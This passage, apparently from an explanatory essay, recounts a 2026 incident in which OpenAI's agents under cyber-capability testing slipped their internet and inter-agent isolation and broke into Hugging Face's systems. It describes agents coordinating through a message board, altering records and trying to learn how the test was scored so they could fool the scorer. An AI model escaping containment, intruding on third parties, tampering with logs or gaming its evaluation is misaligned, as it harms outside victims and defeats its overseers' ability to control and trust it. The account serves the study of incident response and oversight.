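The user's private knowledge doesn't help with every alarm. For example, it can't clear an agent of leaking the guests' names, because the guests never agreed to anything with the user. The insurance also pays out on false alarms, so a provider whose users filed a claim for every alarm in the first row would pay about eleven claims for each real violation.

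### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. A technical report from OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) show who noticed what:

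| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | From what | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to the test and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert about an outage | Took the affected software offline; testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own security records | Removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published a disclosure |
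| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about odd activity in its own systems | Began the investigation that led to its agents |
| 20 July | Both companies | Stolen credentials that matched | Connected the two investigations |

OpenAI had the first chance to notice, and in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand how significant the messages were.

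Hugging Face didn't need to know about any of this. It hadn't allowed an outsider to run commands on its production servers, so the commands were wrong whatever the intruder wanted. Its software for sorting security alerts, which used a language model, detected the break-in by linking several alerts.

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. A smaller company might not have had a suitable model ready, or the computers to run it.

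Hugging Face couldn't identify the culprit. It said in its disclosure that it didn't know which model had powered the attack, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a possible victim. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. This is the thin identity problem that Arbel and colleagues describe, and the two companies solved it by sharing what each had found.

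OpenAI was also fairly lucky to be investigating, because the alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion by agents into its own network. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done to somebody else.

OpenAI's first public account made the discovery sound more evenly shared than the August report does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises that account as saying that OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the teams then contacted each other. The August report doesn't contradict this, but it shows that Hugging Face had gone public three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

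Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes from it at length. The company reconstructed those actions by matching its own logs with logs it had recovered from an outside computer the agents had taken over. Most victims couldn't count on finding the intruder's records.

Outside investigators came last, and they needed OpenAI's permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

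OpenAI initially gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The extra material led them to revise their report substantially, which suggests that a watchdog's findings can depend heavily on the records it receives. There were too many transcripts for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents, did the analysis. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

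Agents had also altered a small part of the records, and the investigators couldn't rule out changes that they had missed.

OpenAI helped set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. None covered the reasons for letting the test continue in June. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had things to disclose after both reports came out on 26 August. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine causes as well, such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

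The agents' motive remained in dispute. Hugging Face, working mainly from the agents' actions, believed they wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had decided their tasks were impossible and hoped to fool the scorer. OpenAI's report describes the attack more generally as a by-product of trying to solve the test.

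None of these explanations would have made the break-in acceptable to Hugging Face. The motive matters more to OpenAI, which has to prevent another break-in, and perhaps to a court.

It was also unclear who should judge the incident. A browser's maker can remove a careless CA from its list of trusted CAs, but Hugging Face could only repair its systems and report an unknown attacker to law enforcement. OpenAI itself shut down the test and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. In August, Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The post compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment got out of control. A jury convicted its author, Robert Morris, under the same Act. But Morris had released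 the worm himself, while OpenAI says it never intended its agents to leave the test.
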